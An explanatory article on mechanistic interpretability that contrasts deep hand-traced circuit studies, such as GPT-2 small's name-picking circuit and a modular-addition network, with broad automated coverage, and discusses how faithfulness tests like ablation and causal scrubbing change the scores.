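# Detailed circuit case studies and broad automated coverage in mechanistic interpretability

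## What depth and breadth mean when explaining a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out which of its internal parts matter, what they compute, and how they pass results to one another. A network learns its parameters during training, and a large model has billions of them. Its developers therefore know how they trained it, but not what method it learned for adding two numbers or finishing a sentence.

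Researchers trying to explain a model can aim for depth or breadth. In a deep case study, they try to account nearly completely for one behaviour, meaning a pattern in the model's outputs on a defined set of inputs, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In broad coverage work, they seek some account of many behaviours, or of most of the model's parts, and usually use automated tools for most of the work. Both approaches use the same few concepts.

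### Inside a transformer

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer of the model adds something. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ updates the stream *h* in two steps:

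h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Follow the two steps back to the first layer and the stream at any point equals the token's original vector plus the output of every block so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at a transformer, and much later work depends on it, because a researcher can take a sum apart term by term. (A normalisation step also rescales the stream between blocks. Researchers usually absorb it into the neighbouring terms, which is an approximation.)

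"Attn" is the attention block. It contains several attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original size. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model is most likely to output the tokens with the highest scores.

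A component is whatever part of this machinery a researcher treats as one unit, usually a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

### Features, and how researchers extract them

Single neurons are often a poor choice of thing to explain, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to excite this neuron as much as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than something cats and cars have in common. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and the connections between them are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

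The usual explanation is superposition. A network may hold more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in the space of activations (a particular combination of neuron values) rather than as a single neuron. A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. The concepts then interfere slightly with one another, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the result to a compressed copy of a larger network whose neurons each have one meaning. For large language models this is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has more than enough neurons for its concepts.

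A feature, then, is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z*, and its decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder has to describe each activation with a handful of entries from a large dictionary, and every entry in the dictionary is a candidate feature. If one entry is active on "blue", "navy" and "azure" and on little else, and if turning it up makes the model write about blue things, a researcher has good grounds to call it a feature for blue.

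The dictionaries lose information, sometimes a lot of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry autoencoder, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. A dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained only on general text had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, whereas ones whose training text included chat conversations did.

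### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. One of the simplest circuits continues repeated sequences. For example, given A B C A B, the model should output C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C contains the information that the previous token was B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that information and raises the score of C.

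Ablation is the crudest way to test such a story. A researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks what changes. If the story about repeated sequences is right, ablating the first head should lower the score of C, because the trace that the second head uses will be missing.

Activation patching is more precise. Instead of deleting a component's activation, the researcher replaces it with the activation the same component had on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Written out, the effect of a set of components *S* on an input *x* is

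s(S, x) = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where *M* is a score such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. A component that helps settle that the answer is a city at all will show no effect here, because both prompts call for a city.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To test this, the researcher ablates or patches everything outside the circuit and runs the model. If the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit has recovered 75% of the behaviour.

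### Finding a part versus explaining it

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does. If patching a head changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, researchers have localised part of the behaviour. An explanation would also describe what the head does, for instance that it copies the country's name from where it appears in the prompt to the end of the sentence. Researchers could use that claim to predict what happens on prompts nobody has tried yet.

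Automation has advanced much faster on localisation than on interpretation. Since 2023 researchers have had programs that search a model's connections, discard those that make little difference to a chosen behaviour, and return the rest as a circuit. People still mostly work out what the remaining components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tries giving this step to AI agents and calls it largely manual. *S^3martCirc* (September 2026), which presents a new search method, similarly describes most circuit research as locating components first and then interpreting them by hand.

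Labelling a single neuron or feature is fairly easy to automate, which matters for broad coverage. A language model reads the passages on which the neuron is most active and proposes what they have in common. Researchers were doing this for neurons in language models by 2023. But the label describes what activates the neuron, and it can leave out how later parts of the network use its output. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that the method tends to produce plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a plausible label is weak evidence of a real unit of the model's computation.

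### Depth

The depth of an explanation depends partly on its faithfulness, the share of the behaviour it recovers. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, though they cite no measurements for that range.

A percentage means little unless the reader knows how strict the test was. Averaging over a whole dataset is lenient because a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual examples, as Sharkey and colleagues report from earlier work. Researchers can also require that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts (minimality), that nothing important to the behaviour lie outside it (completeness), or that the account correctly predict the result of a new intervention. A very demanding test is to rebuild the mechanism from scratch, as Olah and colleagues did for a family of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1.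 They set all the weights by hand, following the algorithm they believed the neurons used, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

The remaining measure of depth is whether the account describes what each part does. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish this, since a circuit made up of the whole model would score 100% without explaining anything. This measure is easy to overlook because a high score feels like understanding.

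### Breadth

Breadth also has three measures: how many behaviours an account covers, over what range of inputs, and what share of the model's components it describes. These can vary independently. For example, two studies of the same behaviour might cover different ranges of inputs, one using sentences from a few fixed templates and the other using the far messier text that people type. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring input coverage as the fraction of inputs on which intervening on the circuit has at least a chosen minimum effect.

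A circuit often includes only a small share of a model's components. The best-known circuit traced by hand, which picks the right name to complete a sentence in the language model GPT-2 small, consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The other 118 may have functions that this task doesn't require.

How much breadth is needed depends on the purpose. Monitoring a model for one kind of bad behaviour might require understanding only a narrow range of inputs, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, while a formal proof about the model could require understanding all of them.

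Since researchers' time is limited, more depth usually means less breadth. The two are still separate quantities, as four common kinds of work show.

| Kind of work | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit worked out by hand | Measured faithfulness, experiments designed for each part, a stated role for most parts | One behaviour, often on templated inputs, few components |
| Circuit found automatically | Measured faithfulness, no roles | Any behaviour for which someone has built a dataset; the search considers every component but keeps few |
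| Catalogue of neuron descriptions | No behaviour recovered; a test of whether each description predicts when its neuron is active | Wide range of text, up to every neuron in the model |
| Graph of one prompt | Labelled features and the influences between them, in a substitute network that only approximates the model | One output on one prompt, but the prompt can be about anything |

Even if the first two rows have identical faithfulness scores, the handmade circuit is the deeper account because it assigns roles to its components. The catalogue could cover a whole model without explaining how the model does any particular thing. The attribution graph in the last row covers only a single input, but it is still incomplete because it omits whatever the substitute network fails to capture.

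### Where the choice came from

In 2020 it wasn't obvious that researchers would have to choose between depth and breadth. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Their essay opened a series in the online journal Distill intended to do this for InceptionV1. The organisers thought a group could manage the model's roughly 10,000 neurons, and under that plan enough detailed work would eventually cover the whole model.

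If circuits recur from model to model, as the third claim holds, work on one model helps explain the others. If they mostly don't, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Their evidence for recurrence was anecdotal, as they said, and came from a couple of simple visual features. They also acknowledged that being rigorous meant making narrower claims, since a statement about a circuit covers far less than one about the model's overall behaviour.

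Large language models made explaining a model neuron by neuron look hopeless. Olah (2023) acknowledged in *Interpretability Dreams* that they contain millions of neurons and probably many more features. The essay discusses two ways to cope. One is to look for larger structure among the features, such as families whose members differ only in angle or in language, so that people can understand many features at once. The other is to have AI systems do the interpreting. Olah thought there was a significant chance that automation would be very important, but hoped to manage without it, partly because anyone who uses one AI system to check the safety of another needs a reason to trust the first.

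## Working out one circuit by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit of 26 attention heads that picks the right name in GPT-2 small. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

### The task and how to score it

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, choosing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each name, place and object was a single token, and either the subject or the indirect object could be named first.

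The main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

The experiments also needed sentences without the relevant information, so the researchers filled each template with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". In these sentences, no name repeats and there is no single right answer. To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over such sentences. An average over the ordinary sentences would have been a poor replacement because every ordinary sentence repeats a name. That average would still carry the information that some name had appeared twice, which the circuit relies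 on.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head may act on the output directly or only through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It measures the influence of one head (the sender) on one later point in the model (the receiver) in four runs:

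1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every activation.
2. Run it on the three-name version and save those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name run and every other head frozen at its original output. Record what would now reach the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute normally.

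Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through them. The MLPs are recomputed, so influence that passes through them still counts as direct. The fall in logit difference in the fourth run measures how much the path matters. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Once they had found the important senders, they treated those as the next receivers.

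### Backwards from the answer

With the output as receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the three heads copy whatever name they attend to. They found that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. They also passed the vector at a name's position through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that position, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

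Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the scores of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the training penalty when it is wrong.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query at the current position with a key at each earlier one, then collects information, called the value, from the positions it attends to. Other heads can therefore influence it through its queries, keys or values. Using path patching to the name movers' queries, the researchers identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four S-inhibition heads because these heads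 normally reduce attention to the subject.

These heads might be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To tell the two apart, the researchers built sentences in which one piece of information was correct while the other was random or reversed, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. A simple formula fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

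Here *position* is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and *name* is 1, 0 or −1 for correct, random or reversed. The formula gives 3.30 when both are correct (3.55 measured) and −3.30 when both are reversed (−3.16 measured), in which case the model favours "John". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The circuit mostly works by marking a place in the sentence to avoid, though a person would probably describe the method as dropping the repeated name.

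The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so something must have put the position of the first "John" there. Using path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values, the researchers found two pairs of heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Induction heads were the second-layer heads in the earlier example of a repeated sequence. Here, two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, play the role of the first-layer head in that example. Altering only the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop the researchers had seen from the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the names produced less than 8%.

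### The circuit on one sentence

In the example sentence, the previous token heads at "went" record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to "went". Both groups add a signal that marks the name as a repeat and indicates where it first appeared. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this signal from the second "John" and add it to the stream, where it shapes the name movers' queries. The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while the negative name movers partly counteract this.

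| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
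| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies |

Some of these labels are less certain than they appear in the table. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. Induction heads normally help the model repeat a sequence, so they should raise the score of "went" at the second "John". But in this circuit, other heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position, and the researchers did not work out how.

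### Backup heads

Most classes contain several heads doing similar work. To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers removed all three known ones at once. They expected the behaviour to break down, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that several heads that had contributed little before were now writing the right name to the output. The negative name movers subtracted less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help. Wang and colleagues added to the circuit the eight strongest replacements that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name mover heads, though they describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

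They guess, without testing it, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Whatever the cause, the effect is a problem for judging importance by ablation. A researcher who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads when nothing is ablated.

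### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after removing everything outside the circuit (except the MLPs, which they left alone throughout). Faithfulness is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

That is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

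A cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, did better on this test, with a gap of only 0.1. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset *K* of the circuit's heads, the gap

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". If removing the same heads stops the circuit but not the full model, then something outside the circuit can do their job. The crude circuit fails when *K* is the set of name movers, because the full model still has its backups.

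A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps for the full circuit. But when the researchers built up subsets one head at a time to find the worst case, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The 26-head circuit did about as badly as the crude one in this search. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The account therefore leaves out something that can matter a great deal, at least when parts of the circuit are missing.

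Minimality checks for passengers. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* of other heads for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set *K* is there because similar heads can cover for one another. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already gone, removing 8.10 takes the score from 1.01 to 0.24, a change equal to 22% of 3.56. For backup head 9.0 the best the researchers found was a change from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. All 26 heads reached at least 1%, which is not a demanding standard.

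If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, as the account holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. To test this prediction, they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The wrong name then scored higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. Inserting an extra mention of John instead did not have this effect, so the additional sentence itself was not the cause.

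Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The model still favoured the right name in about three-quarters of the altered sentences, even though a strict rule of discarding repeated names would leave no name to choose.

### What the study left out

The account's largest omission is the MLPs. It gives them no role, although the behaviour clearly depends on them. Removing any one MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing every MLP after the first turned the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The account also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The researchers did not have time to check in the weights that the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions.

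The range of sentences was narrow too. In every template exactly one name repeats, and the subject gives or says something to the other person. The only real departure was the sentences that repeated both names. In those, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account does not cover. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later examined such variants and found that the heads kept their functions, with some added connections. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again wrote directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

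### A network that adds

A much fuller account is possible when a network is small and does only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do modular addition. Given two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

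The network learned to treat numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/113. The first matrix in the network turns *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for *b*. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrices compare the result with every candidate answer *c*:

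cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This cosine has its maximum value of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network adds the cosines for several frequencies to get the score of *c*.

For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which is 7 more than 113, so the answer modulo 113 is 7. At frequency 1, the number 100 is an angle of 100/113 of a turn, and 20 is an angle of 20/113. The two angles add up to one full turn plus 7/113, which is the same direction as the angle for 7.

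One frequency is not enough in practice, because wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for 15. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong answer about 1.4.

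The evidence comes partly from the weight matrices, which Nanda and colleagues broke down into waves of different frequencies using a Fourier transform. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were more than negligible in the matrix that encodes the inputs, and the later layers used five of those. The combined matrix from neurons to output scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula with five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula at one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

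Ablations also supported this explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network noticeably worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. In a harder test than any in the GPT-2 study, Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with the formulas describing them, which raised an already tiny loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

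The account also helped explain grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and then, thousands of steps later, suddenly start getting new ones right. Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could measure how much of the method was present at each step. The method built up gradually from about step 1,400, well before performance on new examples improved. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

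Looking back on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, Nanda calls it a proof of concept, says that a small model and a clean task made it unusually easy, and notes that some details of the network remained unexplained. Four networks trained from different random starting points used the same method, but with different sets of three or four frequencies. According to follow-up studies reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change the method itself.

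The choice of mathematical tool also matters. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. A transform suited to multiplication showed that the network uses a few frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents. A researcher who used only the first transform could easily have concluded that the network had no simple method.

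### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, returned to GPT-2 small to study a behaviour for which the MLPs do most of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

The researchers used path patching with comparison sentences whose starting year ended in 01. A few attention heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs, mainly the final three, raise the scores of later years. When only this circuit received the real year, the margin was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original.

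The researchers partly explained how the MLPs work. In one MLP, no single neuron could make the comparison, but the combined effect of the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons roughly did. They did not find out how the MLPs work out which years are later. Removing the ordered structure of the years in the model's activations did little harm, although that structure seemed an obvious basis for comparing them. The model also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. When it is given the year a war ended and has to complete the sentence with the year the war started, it uses the same circuit and gives a start year after the end year.

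### What the studies produced and cost

Researchers now routinely look in other tasks and models for the types of heads named in the GPT-2 studies, such as name mover, S-inhibition and duplicate token heads. Path patching also spread quickly, for example to the greater-than study.

The studies also followed a common procedure, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure, and decide which units to treat as components. Then they patch repeatedly, discard whatever makes little difference, and try to explain what is left. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step and tested whether a program could find circuits that people had already found, including the name and year circuits.

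Researchers still use the circuits as test cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the name task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there are earlier findings to compare with. Khan and colleagues, however, left the name circuit out of their benchmark for AI agents because it is well known and a language model might have memorized the published answer.

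These papers give little detail about how much work the analysis took. Nanda and colleagues mention "significant amounts of manual effort" for their one-layer network but don't give hours. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) states that analysing a circuit has typically taken several researchers and substantial time. The papers on the name circuit and the addition network each had five authors, and Wang and colleagues still ran out of time for some of their checks. Conmy and colleagues considered the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more behaviours.

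## How complete a detailed account can be made

The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the behaviour on the test its discoverers used. That figure depends heavily on the test. Stricter tests have lowered it to 50% and then 22%, while some equally reasonable tests put it above 100%.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers who measure a circuit's faithfulness can disable the rest of the model in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them, what to put in place of the missing activations, and whether to intervene at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

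They then retested the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had disabled whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, except at the positions where the circuit uses each head. Disabling connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. Patching in activations from a different sentence, instead of averages, generally gave lower scores, and so did intervening at every position. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others scored below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test that matches this description most closely gave a median well above 100%.

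The result depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and averaging those gives a substantially higher figure. The percentages vary widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

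Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other published circuits. One was for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they patched in activations from an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never gave the right answer, because the patches carried information about the wrong sport. With averages it did far better. (The circuit's discoverers had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't contradict them.)

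Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism was known because a program called Tracr had compiled it from a few lines of code. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching in the connection's value from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the information, and the model fails. In the name task, likewise, zeroing removes the information that a name should come next, while averaging over similar sentences preserves it, so only zeroing tests for the components that supply it. A faithfulness score therefore has no clear meaning unless the researcher also reports the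 ablation method.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and Variengien worked on the name circuit, published *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. Its method uses the explanation being tested to choose the replacements. A researcher first states which parts of the model matter, what each one computes and which inputs it depends on. The test then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, all at once.

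Redwood's illustration is a small model that takes three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number are supposed not to matter. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). At least one of its first two numbers is above 3, so D's answer should be yes.
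2. Pick a random input for which D's answer should also be yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. D depends on A and B, so pick a fresh input for each. A's can be any input whose first number is above 3, because 8 is. B's can be any input whose second number is 3 or less, because 0 is.
4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
5. Treat the inputs to A and B in the same way. A keeps its first number, while its second and third numbers come from a random input.
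6. Run D on this mixture and record the model's output. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the score.

If the explanation is right, the scrubbed model should do about as well as the original. If A also uses the third number, the replacements will scramble that information and the score should fall. Redwood uses activations from real inputs because an average can be a value the model never produces, and averaging removes variation the model may rely on.

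A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it is harder to score well with one. Redwood tested its account of a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. Two versions that spelled out only part of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version recovered 72%. Even the 72% makes the account look better than it is, because the scale's zero point is the original model scored against shuffled answers, which gives a confident model a very high loss. With the full version's replacements, the model's loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 it would have had by ignoring the brackets and always giving the same odds.

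Redwood also used a two-layer model to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. On ordinary web text where induction is likely to help, the account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added further routes for information, recovered 86%.

Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit. He first allowed only the circuit's connections between attention heads and left the MLPs alone, as the original study had. The logit difference fell to 50% of the full model's. When he also restricted which routes could carry information into the circuit, it fell to 22%. Both results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. He attributes the gap between these results and the earlier 87% partly to patching, which does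 more damage here than averaging, and partly to causal scrubbing checking paths as well as heads. The original test still let a name mover head receive information by routes that the circuit diagram leaves out. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. He thinks the circuit may still be one of the best small sets of paths to look at, but that many other paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

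A wrong explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. The test can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can score better by leaving something out. For example, the negative name mover heads hurt performance on sentences where copying a name gives the right answer, so an explanation that ignores them may appear to recover more of the behaviour than it should.

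Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in a later review that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thought few others had adopted it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which in his opinion they are. Another researcher replied that the account of the small modular-addition network had held up quite well under a version of the method.

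### How high the score needs to be

A low score would matter less if the missing part were unimportant noise. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, considers whether it is, using the example of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. Later researchers concluded that across ordinary text this head mostly suppresses copying, meaning that it lowers the score of earlier words that the model was about to repeat. Restricting the head to this behaviour preserved 77% of its benefit to the model. Restricting it to match a more detailed account of how it chooses where to attend preserved only 30 to 40%.

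The sceptical side of the dialogue argued for a threshold of about 99%. Much of a language model's success at predicting text comes from simple things that small models also learn, such as grammar. By a rough estimate, which its proposer wanted to double-check, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. It could miss everything that makes the stronger model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. The other side replied that much of the difference between the two models lies in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. Ablation also disturbs a model in ways unrelated to the explanation, so part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, and a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that half the mechanism is missing.

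### Proofs as a price for explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this ambiguity by using explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. They judged each explanation by how much computation the proof needs and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the actual accuracy.

In one experiment, 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, were trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as strongly for each increase of one, and the model copies whatever the head attends to. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

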